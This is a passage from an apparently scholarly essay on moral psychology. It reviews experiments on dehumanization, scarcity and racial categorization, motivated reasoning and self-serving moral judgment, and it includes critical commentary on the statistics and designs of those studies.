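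The third experiment, with 363 participants, tested whether describing a victim as an individual affects people's willingness to hurt him. Participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would receive $2 million for it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of them read about "a man", and the rest read about John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was ambitious and imaginative but also insecure. People were more willing to hurt the nameless man than John for money (4.64 against 3.90 on the rating scale). When the motive was punishment, the description made no difference (4.04 against 4.13).

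This third result is weaker than it looks. An effect in one condition and none in the other doesn't establish that the conditions differ. That takes a test of the interaction, which here fell short of the usual threshold (p = .086). The "dehumanized" stranger was also only a man people knew very little about, so the experiment may have tested whether familiarity protects a victim. However, FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt, published in 2024, to replicate *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, and classifies it as a success.

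Moral violence closely matches principled harm. Instrumental violence matches exclusion from principles more loosely, because Rai and colleagues describe it as something that perpetrators themselves see as unethical but worth it. If a man breaks someone's thumb for $2 million and feels ashamed, he has wronged a person he still includes in his scope of justice, since he would feel no shame about harming someone he had excluded.

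In two further experiments, Rai and colleagues tested how imagining harm changes people's view of the victim. Participants who imagined harming a stranger for money rated him as less human than those who did not (3.91 against 4.46), but imagining the harm as punishment had no such effect. When the stranger was described as severely lacking in human qualities, participants who imagined punishing him rated him as more human, apparently because people who want to punish need a victim who can be blamed.

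Other psychologists think dehumanization plays a larger part in moral violence than this view allows. In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) combined 120 studies with a total of 128,022 participants. They found that dehumanizing a group predicted support for violence against it, even after accounting for dislike of the group. They argue that dehumanization can also contribute to moral violence, because people who see a group as depraved and incapable of change may come to think violence against it is necessary and even righteous.

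Part of the disagreement is over what "dehumanization" means. Landry and colleagues study open denials that a group is fully human. Researchers often measure these by asking people to place the group on a picture of human evolution that runs from an ape-like ancestor to an upright human. Rai and colleagues measure whether people credit the victim with a mind. In *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018), they say that earlier critics accepted their finding about minds but objected that they had ignored broader senses of dehumanization. A Nazi could believe that his victims planned and suffered as other people do, and still both condemn and exclude them for lacking some moral quality that he thought every true human had.

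Exclusion and blame are also hard to separate in research on the punishment of criminals. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* describes a study in which people who dehumanized offenders recommended harsher and longer sentences, whatever the crime and however outraged they were. How much they liked the offender did not explain this, but a measure of liking may miss a more specific judgment about character. The title of a later paper states the opposing conclusion: *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*. People who call a criminal an animal may mostly mean that he is wicked, as "rotten" does in Bandura's "animalistic, rotten bunch".

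### When the offence is taking a job

Competition for jobs is a conflict of interest, so it allows a more direct test of what people think when a group gets in their way. Hoover, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the role of group-based morality in extreme behavioral expressions of prejudice*, asked Americans how justified it would be to post hate speech about a group on Facebook, hand out hateful flyers, or verbally or physically assault one of its members. In one study, 355 participants read about Mexican immigrants said to be taking jobs in a fictional town. The more morally wrong participants thought it was for the immigrants to take the jobs, the more justified they found the hostile acts. For each standard deviation increase in perceived wrongness, the odds of rating the acts as more justified were about five times as high, even after the researchers controlled for participants'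 general moral values.

People who already hated Mexican immigrants might have judged anything the immigrants did to be wrong, so the researchers invented a group, the Sandirians, and randomly assigned participants to read that it posed a high or a low moral threat. The odds of rating hostile acts as more justified were about four times as high among participants who read about a high threat, with a wide interval of 1.2 to 16.5. When the researchers adjusted for how wrong participants thought it was for Sandirians to take jobs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, which was no longer distinguishable from no difference.

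So people seem to become hostile because they judge that the group has done wrong, as they would in principled harm. Accepting a job is not usually an offence, but some people treat it as one when they face competition. Hoover and colleagues conclude that material threat isn't necessary. In a further experiment, they described moral violations that posed no clear threat to anyone's job or safety. Participants who put a high value on loyalty, authority and purity still found hostile acts more justified the more wrong they thought the group had been.

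However, the design can detect principled harm much more easily than exclusion from principles. Hoover and colleagues asked how justified the acts were but not whether participants thought fairness applied to the group, so a participant who believed that nothing done to Sandirians needed justifying had no way to say so. The adjustment for perceived wrongness also has a weakness, because participants' judgments of how wrong the group was were not randomly assigned, although the description was. Some participants may have condemned the Sandirians because they already felt hostile toward them.

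### Less protection for the harmful

Most people would swat a wasp sooner than a butterfly, and they don't think this is wrong. In *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) studied what gives an entity moral standing, which they define as being able to be wronged and deserving moral consideration. Earlier accounts had explained standing by intelligence and the capacity to feel pain or pleasure. Piazza and colleagues found that an animal's harmfulness lowered its standing independently of both. The animal's harmful disposition was the main factor, and it lowered standing mostly because people were concerned for human welfare.

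This is a simpler explanation of why students protected the useful beetle more than the crop-eating one. They may have been applying a rule they would openly defend, that harmful creatures have a weaker claim on us, without narrowing their scope of justice to suit their interests. The rule still favours the people who hold it, because harm to humans is what counts against the animal. When a beetle eats a farmer's crop, their interests already conflict, and the farmer decides which of them is harmful.

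Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, extended the work to people. In the first of six studies, 60 American adults read about a young man called John, who was described as spending his nights mugging people, working in retail, or giving food and shelter to others. Participants gave less moral standing to harmful targets than to neutral or kind ones, and the pattern held in all six studies. They also credited harmful targets with less capacity to reason, plan and control themselves, which partly explained the lower standing. The last study found that people inferred this deficiency mainly from the offender's behaviour, rather than from a desire to see the offender punished.

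But one item on the scale of moral standing had participants rate how far "this person deserves to be protected from harm", which is a question about desert. A participant could give the mugger a low rating because she thought he deserved harm, while still believing that he was entitled to a fair trial and a proportionate sentence. Hafer and Olson had criticized measures that mix constructs in this way.

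The scale mixes exclusion from justice with deserved harm, and people may mix them in their own thinking too. Medieval English courts could apply the law to declare a man an outlaw, which removed him from the law's protection. If people treat harmful groups in this way, judging that a group deserves harm can put it outside the scope of justice.

### Data that would separate them

Average treatment won't tell exclusion from principles apart from principled harm, because people treat the target badly in both. The difference should show in what makes them treat it better or worse. Let *T* be how well a person treats the target, *D* how well the target does on whatever the person thinks justice depends on (need, effort or innocence, for example), and *I* how much the person stands to gain by treating it badly. A simple model is

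*T* = *a* + *bD* − *cI*,

where *b* is the influence of justice and *c* the influence of self-interest. If people have excluded the target from their principles, *b* is zero, or close to it, and the target's merits make no difference. If they are doing principled harm, *b* is as large as it would be for anybody else, but they believe that *D* is low. Residents who think that the lower town wastes water should release more when they learn that it has mended its pipes, while the engineer's timetable should stay the same.

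Hafer, Conway and colleagues (2013) used a design close to this one in *The relation between people's connection with a target and the perceived importance of justice*. They varied how connected participants felt to a target, for example through similarity, and how well the target met the relevant standard of justice. Participants thought justice was most important when the connection was moderate, and less important when it was very weak or very strong. In the second of the two studies, how well the target met the standard also influenced participants' decisions more when the connection was moderate than when it was at either extreme.

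This is better evidence than a low rating of concern that people sometimes set justice aside, because it shows a change in *b*. It also complicates the picture of a circle with fairness inside and indifference outside. A mother who pays off her son's debts is unlikely to ask whether he deserves it. Justice seems to matter most between people who are neither strangers nor close to each other, and people who are very close may not need it.

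A small *b* doesn't always mean exclusion. The experimenter may have varied a standard the participant doesn't use. Someone who divides water by historical right will ignore news about thrift, even though she is being fair by her own standard. A participant may also be reluctant to believe good news about a rival, so motivated reasoning keeps *D* low whatever the facts. To check for these possibilities, researchers would need to ask participants which standard they were using and what they believed about the target after hearing the news.

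Researchers can also separate the two by testing whether people will give up something of their own to harm a target. People who have merely stopped caring about the target have no reason to harm it when they gain nothing, so their treatment of it should follow *I*, but people who think it deserves to suffer may accept a loss to make it suffer. In the card game that Boukarras and colleagues used, lying to the domineering opponent also earned the liar points, so the motive could be either greed or a wish to punish. Letting players give up some of their own points to reduce the opponent's would have shown how many wanted to punish.

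The two cases need different remedies. The engineer needs to notice the people downstream, and a visit to the dry wells or a rule requiring him to consult those people might be enough. The councillor has already noticed the people she is harming. Telling her that the lower town is owed justice would not change her mind, because she believes it is getting justice. She would have to learn that an earthquake caused the reservoir to leak, or come to see that collective punishment is unfair to the children who live there. In the thumb experiment, giving the stranger a name and a personality made people less willing to hurt him for money but made no difference when they wanted to punish him. Olson, Hafer and their colleagues add that attempts to reduce harm can themselves cause conflict, which is easy to imagine when the people doing the harm believe they are right.

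## Do threat and scarcity move the line between "us" and "them"?

The engineer and the councillor leave the lower town dry for different reasons, but they agree about who lives there. Suppose a hamlet lies between the two towns, and its families have relatives in both. In wet years, the upper town counts the hamlet as its own. In a dry year, the upper town's council decides that the hamlet has always belonged to the lower town and cuts off its water. The council can do this without changing its beliefs about what it owes townspeople or outsiders, because it now counts the hamlet's families as outsiders.

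According to *Not One of Us*, people trust and help members of their own group more, and favour them when sharing out valued resources. A conflict could therefore deprive someone of fair treatment by moving them out of the group. Being moved out of the group isn't the same as moral exclusion, since the council could still think it owes water to outsiders.

### Measuring a boundary with blended faces

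Most experiments on this subject use race, because a computer can blend a Black face with a White one in any proportion. Participants see the blended faces one at a time, in random order, and classify each as Black or White. For each participant, researchers plot how often the answer was "Black" against the proportion of Black features in the face. The points usually follow an S-shaped curve,

P("Black") = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀))),

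where *x* is the proportion of Black features. The threshold, *x*₀, is the blend at which the participant is equally likely to give either answer. The slope, *k*, measures how sharply the answers change around that point.

Suppose a White participant's threshold falls from 50% to 45%. He used to usually call a face with 47% Black features White, and now he usually calls it Black. He has drawn the boundary of his own group more tightly. If only the slope falls, his answers have become less consistent, perhaps because he is tired, but the boundary has not moved.

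These shifts can be very small. In *Looking the Part*, participants classified a 13-step series of faces by race, and they were more likely to answer "Black" when a face was attached to a janitor's uniform than to a business suit. Dividing the effect of the clothing by the effect of the face gives a shift of about a sixth of one step, enough to raise a 50% chance of answering "Black" to about 54%. The experiment involved no danger or shortage, so a threshold can move for reasons unrelated to conflict.

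A face that is half Black and half White has no correct label, so a single threshold reveals little about bias, and only a change in the threshold between conditions is informative. The method also forces a choice that people rarely face in ordinary life. Tskhay and Rule (2015) showed that people sort racially ambiguous faces differently when they are given different answer options.

### Signs of danger

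Miller, Maner and Becker (2010), in *Self-protective biases in group categorization*, ran six studies of how signs of danger affect the way people sort strangers into groups. White participants were more likely to put someone in the out-group if the person looked angry, had masculine features or was moving toward them. Signs of danger had a similar effect when the experimenters invented the groups, so existing stereotypes about a particular group can't fully explain it. The observer's own fears also matter, since in Miller's dissertation of the same title, the bias appeared among White participants who strongly believed they were vulnerable to threats from other people.

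The *Chicago Face Database* found a related pattern in photographs of real multiracial people. Raters saw the people who looked more Black to them as angrier and more threatening. This is a correlation, and the influence could run in either direction.

In most of these studies, the cue to danger was in the face itself. In *Incidental Cues to Threat and Racial Categorization*, Thorstenson, Pazda and colleagues (2019) put it in the background, showing the same ambiguous male faces on red, which people associate with danger, or on blue or grey. In one experiment, 93 participants saw the faces on red and blue backgrounds. On red, they categorized 64% of the faces as Black, compared with 58% on blue. Across all six experiments, the average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.50.

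That average is probably too high. The three experiments with the smallest samples, of 28 to about 40 students, produced the three largest effects, and the experiment with the largest sample, of 193, produced the smallest, at 0.15. This often happens when small studies are published only if they find an effect. The largest effect, 0.81, also seems to have been calculated with a different formula from the one that fits the larger experiments, which would give about 0.40.

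Thorstenson and colleagues expected red to matter only when people associate the possible out-group with danger. Red had no reliable effect with faces blended from Asian and White originals (0.13 standard deviations, p = .42), but the experiment had fewer than 40 participants, too few to rule out a small effect.

The kind of threat may also determine who counts as "them". *Pathogen Threat and In-group Cooperation* describes an experiment by Makhanova and colleagues in which White Americans thought about disease. Those who didn't usually worry about germs then tended to class elderly people of any race as out-group members. People may take old age as a sign of illness, though it has little to do with the danger of assault.

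### Hard times

An economic shortage is closer to a conflict of interest than danger is. In *Does This Recession Make Me Look Black?*, Rodeheffer, Hill and Lord (2013) describe two experiments they published the year before. In the first, 71 White undergraduates watched a slideshow about either a collapsing or a booming economy. They then classified 20 faces, each a blend of one Black and one White face. Students who saw the collapse called 9.35 of the faces Black on average, compared with 7.82 for those who saw the boom (p = .034).

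This left open whether bad news had raised the number or good news had lowered it. In the second experiment, 81 White students solved analogy problems whose words concerned scarcity, abundance or neither. On average, the scarcity group called 9.78 faces Black, the abundance group 7.62 and the neutral group 7.39. Scarcity therefore seemed to have raised the number, and abundance made no difference.

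Even after thinking about scarcity, students called slightly fewer than half the faces Black. Every face was an even blend, so this group's answers were closer to an even split than those of the other two groups, which leaned toward "White". Scarcity therefore made the students less willing to count a face as part of their group, but it didn't make them see the faces less accurately. The samples were also small, and *Psychological Science* published a *Corrigendum* to the original article, so the corrected figures may differ from those in the 2013 account.

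Krosch and Amodio (2014), in *Economic scarcity alters the perception of race*, used a graded series of faces to estimate people's thresholds for calling a face Black. Their first study had 70 mostly White participants, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Participants who agreed more with statements such as "When Blacks make economic gains, Whites lose out economically" had lower thresholds. This correlation is relevant to conflicts of interest because the statement describes one group's gain as the other's loss. But people who believe it may also differ from others in ways that explain the correlation.

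In the second study, an experiment, a word appeared for 20 milliseconds before each face, too briefly for participants to notice. Some participants got words about scarcity, and others got neutral words or unpleasant words unrelated to scarcity. Thresholds were lowest after the scarcity words. Without the unpleasant words as a control, a bad mood could have explained the result.

### From faces to money

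Krosch and Amodio then looked for a link to how people share money. Participants picked out Black faces from images overlaid with random visual noise. From each group's choices, the researchers constructed a picture of the Black face that the group seemed to have in mind. The scarcity group's picture was darker and more stereotypically Black than the control group's. New participants, who did not know where the pictures came from, divided $15 between the two faces (Medical Xpress, 2014) and gave less to the one from the scarcity group.

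This link is indirect. Both pictures represented a Black person, so the result concerns how stereotypical someone looks, not whether anyone moved from one group to another. The people who divided the money were not the ones who had thought about scarcity, and they were dividing it between two other people, so they gained nothing by being unfair.

Later work measured perception and sharing in the same people. In *Scarcity Disrupts the Neural Encoding of Black Faces* (2019), Krosch and Amodio scanned participants' brains while describing resources either as scarce or in neutral terms. Under scarcity, a region that responds to faces was less active for Black faces than for White ones. This reduction was associated with lower activity in the striatum, a region involved in judging value, and the two together predicted giving less to Black recipients. Here too, the researchers measured how fully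 the brain processes a face, not which group the participant puts it in. None of their experiments shows that people who reclassify someone as "them" because of scarcity then give that person less.

Scarcity also does not affect everyone's sharing in the same way. In *Race and Recession*, Krosch, Tyler and Amodio (2017) studied how people divided money between Black and White recipients. When money seemed scarce, participants with little personal motivation to avoid prejudice gave less to Black recipients than to White ones, but those with a strong motivation did not.

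### A narrower group or a stereotype about poverty?

White participants who call more faces Black after thinking about scarcity may be guarding their own group, or they may associate Black people with poverty, so that thinking about debt or unemployment brings Black people to mind. The two explanations predict the same shift for White participants but opposite shifts for Black participants, who should call fewer ambiguous faces Black if they are guarding their group and more if they associate Black people with poverty.

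Pilucik and Madsen (2017), in *The Effect of Economic Scarcity Priming on Perception of Race*, ran this comparison with 34 Black and 30 White participants, using the recession slides from the earlier work. After the slides, the share of faces labeled Black rose from 49% to 58% among Black participants and from 53% to 57% among White participants. It also rose from 52% to 57% among 31 Asian participants, for whom neither label placed a face in their own group. The share rose in all three groups, as the poverty stereotype predicts.

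The experiment has flaws, though. Everyone saw the neutral slides before the scarcity slides, a fixed order like the one in Opotow's beetle experiment. Some of the statistics also look wrong. The test for a difference between Black and White participants is reported with an *F* of 0.135 and a *p* of .14, but an *F* that small would give a *p* of about .7. Even so, the result is hard to explain as people only guarding their own group, because an order effect would have had to push Black participants, by chance, in the opposite direction from the one that explanation predicts.

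Other findings support the stereotype account. The janitor's uniform had the same effect as the recession slides, without any scarcity. *Economic scarcity increases racial stereotyping in beliefs and face representation* (2022) reports that perceiving scarcity made people stereotype Black Americans more. In one of its studies, described by PsyPost (2022), 165 mostly White participants each got $10 to share with a partner. To create a sense of scarcity, the researchers told some that they could have got $100 and others that $10 was the maximum. Those who thought they had missed out on $90 were more likely to report knowing stereotypes of Black Americans as having low socioeconomic status. The researchers suggest that stereotyping may help justify discrimination, so the two explanations are not entirely separate.

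### A test in a real recession

Priming studies, which try to influence people with brief cues, often fail to replicate, especially when the cues are subliminal. Antunes, Gonçalves and colleagues (2023) therefore studied real hardship in *Influence of Economic Scarcity on Race Perception*. In 2021, during the pandemic, they compared 136 Brazilians whose families had received emergency government aid with 135 whose families had not. Each participant classified 176 computer-generated faces on an 11-step scale from White to Black.

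The average threshold was 5.89 in the first group and 5.94 in the second (p = .727). The difference is 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 in the opposite direction to about 0.3 in the predicted one. That excludes an effect as large as in the first recession experiment (0.51), but not a small one. Unemployment in the family made no reliable difference either. Participants who had lost more than three quarters of their household income had a lower threshold, 5.17, but there were only 14 of them, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers replaced outlying values.

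Several things besides scarcity might explain the failure. Brazilians see skin colour more as a continuum and may not sort people as Americans do. Participants who scored high on a racism scale needed more Black features before they called a face Black (6.05 against 5.68), the reverse of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that denying that someone is Black can be a way of denying that racial injustice exists. People who are short of money may not be thinking about it while they look at faces, whereas a scarcity slideshow makes people think about scarcity just beforehand. *The Development of White-Asian Categorization* found no clear shift of the boundary with White–Asian blends, and suggests that such effects may fade as people get used to a long series of faces.

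Signs of danger in a person's face seem to move the line between "us" and "them" more reliably than economic scarcity does. Scarcity may move the line when people have just been reminded of it, but the best test outside the laboratory found no effect, and Pilucik and Madsen's results suggest that the laboratory effect may not be about group membership at all.

### Doubtful cases and the cost of a mistake

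Even when nothing threatens them, people tend to classify a stranger as an outsider if they aren't sure whether he belongs to their group. Psychologists call this the in-group overexclusion effect, and it is stronger in people who identify strongly with their group. People also tend to assign multiracial people to their minority group, a similar habit called hypodescent.

Overexclusion looks like hostility, but a person who wants only to avoid mistakes would do the same under some conditions. A village guard who must decide whether to open the gate can go wrong by admitting an enemy, at a cost of *A*, or by turning away a friend, at a cost of *R*. If the stranger is a friend with probability *p*, opening the gate has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and keeping it shut has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. The guard does best to open it when *p* is at least

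*A* / (*A* + *R*).

If admitting an enemy is as bad as turning away a friend, the guard should admit anyone who is at least 50% likely to be a friend. If admitting an enemy is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%. Suppose he thinks a stranger is 70% likely to be a friend. The expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if he opens the gate and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if he keeps it shut. So he turns away someone he believes is probably a friend, out of caution, without wishing to exclude anyone.

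Thorstenson and colleagues report that other psychologists have explained the effect of threat by comparing the harm done by two mistakes. Excluding a harmless person usually does less harm than admitting a hostile one, and admitting someone with an angry face would do more harm still. On this account, threat makes participants stricter about whom they admit, without changing how they see the face or what they think they owe to friends and enemies.

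The bar also depends on whose losses the guard counts. Suppose that when he turns away a friend, the village loses 1 and the friend loses another 3 by spending the night outside. If the guard gives the friend's loss a weight *w* between 0 and 1, then *R* is 1 + 3*w*. A guard who ignores the friend's loss has the 80% bar. If he counts it in full, *R* is 4 and the bar falls back to 50%. A stranger who is 70% likely to be a friend gets in if *w* is more than about a quarter. So a guard can sincerely say that he is only being careful while giving very little weight to the losses of the people he turns away.

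### Telling caution from self-interest

Caution explains the effects of danger better than it explains the effects of scarcity. In danger, people have reason to find out whether a stranger is a friend or an enemy, because an enemy would do harm that a friend would not. But when bread is short, a friend eats as much as an enemy, so doubt about who someone is matters only to people who already think members have a stronger claim to the bread than outsiders. That belief may be fair or selfish, but it is a judgment about who deserves a share, and caution alone doesn't produce it.

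How people treat those who certainly belong can distinguish caution from self-interest. Under the guard's formula, someone who is certainly a friend has *p* = 1 and gets in however much harm an enemy would do. As the danger grows, a cautious person should therefore turn away more of the doubtful cases, but never someone who is certainly a friend. If people start to redefine undoubted members, such as a family who have lived in the upper town for three generations, as outsiders, caution cannot be the reason.

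A more telling experiment would vary whether an extra member helps or hurts the rest of the group. Participants could sort the same ambiguous strangers into or out of their group twice, once when the group is about to share a prize and once when it is about to share a debt. The strangers would pose no danger in either case, and each one included would reduce everyone else's share of the prize or debt. People acting out of caution should draw the same boundary both times, while people acting out of self-interest should include more strangers when sharing the debt.

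The same participants could then divide money with the people they had sorted, to link where they draw the boundary with how fairly they treat people. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, explain why the choice of game matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, people may favour their own group because they care more about its members or because they expect them to cooperate in return. In a dictator game, one player decides how much to give and the other has to accept it. The recipient can't betray or repay anyone, so giving less to an outsider can't be a precaution against betrayal.

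*Signal Detection on the Battlefield* suggests that caution isn't the only motive for excluding people. Participants classified faces as "friend" or "enemy" after the researchers had put some participants in a self-protective state of mind and others in a vengeful one. Overall, they leaned slightly toward "friend", the reverse of overexclusion. But they were biased toward calling Arab men enemies, although the researchers had told them that ethnicity was no guide. Both states of mind strengthened this bias. A wish for revenge is not a reason to be careful, so people can become stricter about whom they call a friend even when they aren't trying to avoid mistakes. Revenge is not a material interest either, so the experiment doesn't show that people redraw the boundary for gain.

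The experiment with the prize and the debt should also record how likely participants think it is that each stranger belongs. Someone who stands to gain might not knowingly raise the bar. Motivated reasoning might instead lead him to give a 45% chance to a stranger he would otherwise have rated at 70%. He would then turn the stranger away even with a bar of 50%, and his estimate would look honest and careful. If he gave the same stranger a higher estimate when there was a debt to share, the money would be the likely cause.

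## Do people narrow their moral concern because it suits them?

In motivated reasoning, people steer toward a conclusion they want, within the limits of what seems plausible. This might bias their estimates of who belongs to their group. If they decide whom they owe fairness in the same way, then a conflict of interest narrows their scope of justice because a narrower scope is convenient. This claim is stronger than the claim that conflict makes people careful about mistakes, and it needs its own evidence.

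### A conclusion has to look reasonable

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between wanting the right answer, whatever it is, and wanting a particular answer. Both motives affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people bring to a question. People who want to be right use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer use the ones most likely to produce it. In some of the research Kunda reviewed, people relied less on ethnic stereotypes when evaluating essays if they had a reason to be accurate, such as expecting to justify their judgments.

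Much of this happens through selective memory. Someone who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures and come up with a theory of why her personality suits her to academic work. Her memories may all be accurate and her theory sensible. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she has considered only part of what she knows, or that she could have used the rest to argue the opposite.

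Kunda also argued that people try to construct a justification for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they adopt the conclusion only if they can find enough to support it. When the arguments against it are strong, they often have to accept a conclusion they dislike.

A resident of the upper town who wants to keep more of the river may remember that the lower town left its fountains running through the last drought and forget that it once lent her own town a pump. She can then believe that the lower town is careless, but she will find it much harder to believe that its people don't need water or that her cousins there have no claim to fair treatment. So if motivated reasoning narrows people's moral concern, it should most easily exclude those whose claim to fair treatment was already open to argument.

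Kunda also had to answer an objection from the 1970s. Critics had pointed out that every experiment that seemed to show wishful reasoning had another explanation. People may reach conclusions in their own favour because those conclusions are more plausible, given what they already believe. A resident who has heard all her life about the lower town's waste, and seldom about her own town's, would blame the lower town even if she had no use for the water. To show that self-interest matters, a researcher has to change what people stand to gain without changing what they know about the target.

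### Ways to keep a clear conscience

Putting the victim outside the scope of justice is only one way to harm someone without feeling guilty. Albert Bandura, who ran the experiment with the overheard insults, described eight mechanisms by which people switch off their moral standards without giving them up, and called this moral disengagement.

Some of these mechanisms change how a person sees the act. She can find a worthy purpose for it, describe it in bland language, or compare it with something worse. A council might say it is protecting its citizens, call the closing of the sluice a flow adjustment, and point out that another town has dammed its river altogether. Other mechanisms reduce her sense of responsibility, by letting her pass it to whoever gave the order or spread it among so many people that nobody feels much of it. She can also play down the consequences or avoid learning about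 them, and she can dehumanize the victims or blame them for what happens to them.

Of the eight mechanisms, only dehumanizing and blaming victims change what the councillor thinks of the people she harms. These two correspond roughly to the states of mind that Olson, Hafer and their colleagues separated, since dehumanizing people can exclude them from one's principles and blaming them makes the harm seem deserved. With the other six, she can believe that fairness applies fully to the lower town and still feel no remorse while its wells run dry. People who do harm without remorse may be using one of these six, so their lack of remorse doesn't show that they have excluded their victims.

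Susan Opotow and her co-author Weiss described three things people deny in environmental disputes: how severe the harm is, who it affects, and their own part in causing it. An upstream resident might say that the wells are only a little low, that hardly anyone lives along that stretch of the river, or that the weather, not the sluice, emptied the wells. Only the denial about who is affected leaves people out of consideration.

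Kunda's limit suggests that people will favour whichever denial is easiest to defend. In a drought, it is easy to blame the weather because the weather is partly to blame. The belief that the lower town has no claim to fairness is harder to defend, and someone who has already blamed the weather doesn't need it. A conflict of interest could therefore bias people's reasoning a great deal and hardly change their scope of justice.

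### Why meat makes a good test

Researchers who study meat eating can vary the motive alone, because they can change whether a person is about to eat beef without changing anything about cows. Cows have also done nothing to earn their treatment, so a low opinion of their moral standing is hard to explain as a judgment about what they deserve. That explanation complicates most research on human targets. If people are randomly assigned to eat beef or something else, and those expecting beef grant cows less moral standing, the likeliest reason is that they would find it awkward to grant them more.

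Bastian explains the awkwardness with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Most people eat meat, and many feel some ethical conflict about it. They could relieve the conflict by giving up meat, or use various strategies to avoid changing their behaviour.

Even in this test, expecting to eat beef makes people think of cows as food. That thought could lower their moral concern for cows even if they have no wish to excuse themselves, just as thinking about a recession may bring a stereotype about poverty to mind. An experimenter could check this by having a third group think about beef as food without expecting to eat any. The test may also understate the motive, because people who have eaten meat since childhood may have settled their view of cows long ago, and one more meal gives them little reason to change it.

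As with Opotow's beetles, any effect on people's concern for cows would probably be larger than the effect of a dispute on their concern for one another. A meat eater can find respectable arguments that she owes animals little, but someone who wants to cheat her neighbours has fewer arguments for doing so.

### The same act, with different people gaining

*Moral Tribalism* (Bocian, Cichocka and Wojciszke, 2020) also reviews several experiments that held an act constant and varied who gained from it. In a 1979 study, Messick and Sentis found that people overpaid themselves and underpaid others for identical work. In a 2014 study by DeScioli and colleagues, whether people preferred to divide things equally or by contribution depended on which rule benefited them, and they also judged that rule to be more moral.

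Bocian and Wojciszke had earlier studied how people judge violations of social norms. Participants judged a violation leniently, or even approved of it, when they gained from it, but judged it objectively when their own interests were not involved. Psychologists call this the self-interest bias, which *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) describes as a tendency to rate wrongdoers as more moral when their actions serve one's own interests. Because the gain changed people's verdict on the same violation, prior beliefs are a less likely explanation here than for the resident who grew up hearing about the lower town's waste.

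*Moral Tribalism* tests whether people show the same bias on behalf of their group. In one experiment, 185 Polish and British participants read an invented news story in which a pub owner threw out foreign customers after someone else had provoked a quarrel, and a local prosecutor dropped the case against him. Some participants read a version in which the owner and prosecutor were their compatriots, and the others read one in which the customers were. Participants rated on a five-point scale how moral the prosecutor had been.

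On average, participants rated their own country's prosecutor no better than the foreign one. A difference appeared only when the researchers took account of collective narcissism, the belief that one's own group is great but that others don't appreciate it. Participants who scored high rated their compatriot almost half a point higher than the foreigner, while those who scored low rated him about half a point lower. The researchers repeated the experiment with 404 British participants and found the same pattern, though those high in collective narcissism preferred their compatriot by about a third of a point.

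Some people excused a decision because it favoured their side, while others held their own side to a stricter standard. The researchers suggest that people low in collective narcissism may want to distance themselves from compatriots who behave questionably. Whatever the reason, the bias reverses in some people, so it can't be an automatic result of belonging to a group that gains.

In the pub story, however, the prosecutor who served the participant's group also belonged to it, so participants may have been loyal to a fellow Pole or Briton without caring who gained. Bocian and colleagues separated loyalty from interest in a study of 711 Americans, who read about President Trump's decision to remain a partner of Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. One version of the article stressed that the partnership benefited the American economy, and the other mentioned the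 world economy instead.

In the paper's most direct test of group interest, stressing the national interest did not reliably change the average judgment. It raised the rating of the decision's morality by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale among participants high in collective narcissism, but made no reliable difference among those low in it. The combination of national interest and collective narcissism explained only 0.4% of the variation in judgments. The average rating was 2.35, so most participants had already condemned the decision, and their judgments may have been hard to change.

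The researchers found a much larger gap when they asked Democrats and Republicans about the Senate's vote to confirm Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court after Christine Blasey Ford accused him of sexual assault. On a seven-point scale, the parties differed by about 2.7 points among people low in partisan collective narcissism and 4.4 points among those high in it. But the researchers did not vary anything in this study, and the two sides may have differed over whether the accusation was true. Critics raised the same objection earlier, that people with different beliefs will reach different verdicts even if they are all trying to be fair.

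Bocian and colleagues conclude that ordinary attachment to a group doesn't produce the bias, but their data support this less firmly than they suggest. In three of the four studies, people who identified more with their nation or party showed a stronger bias when the researchers analysed identification by itself. The effect disappeared once they accounted for collective narcissism, but the two traits tend to occur in the same people, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

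All four studies measured how moral a decision seemed, not what participants thought they owed the people it harmed. A participant who approved of her compatriot's decision may have judged that the customers had been treated fairly. The experiments give some evidence that interest distorts moral judgment, but they can't show which of Bandura's mechanisms or Opotow and Weiss's denials participants used.

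### Not wanting to know

People can also protect their interests by choosing what to find out. Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, contrasted two ways morality might influence someone who wants to buy grapes but suspects the growers exploit farm workers. If she has a moral preference, harm to the workers counts against the grapes as a bad taste would. If she has a moral constraint, she cares only about enjoying the grapes but obeys an inner rule against buying them when harm is too likely. Rabin argued that people pursue their preferences but look for ways around their constraints.

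In the model, *v* is her enjoyment of the grapes, a number between 0 and 1, and *q* is the probability that buying them causes harm of size 1. The shopper with a moral preference gets *v* − *q* from buying, so she buys when *q* is no greater than *v*. The constrained shopper gets *v* if *q* is below her limit, and otherwise doesn't buy. If her limit equals *v*, the two shoppers make the same choice whatever they believe, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them act on given beliefs.

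The two shoppers behave differently when they can choose what to learn. Suppose *v* is 0.5, both initially think harm is 40% likely, and information is free. The shopper with a moral preference finds out the truth and buys the grapes only if they are harmless, so she has a 60% chance of buying and never causes harm. The constrained shopper's estimate is already below her limit, so she buys the grapes without finding out and has a 40% chance of causing harm.

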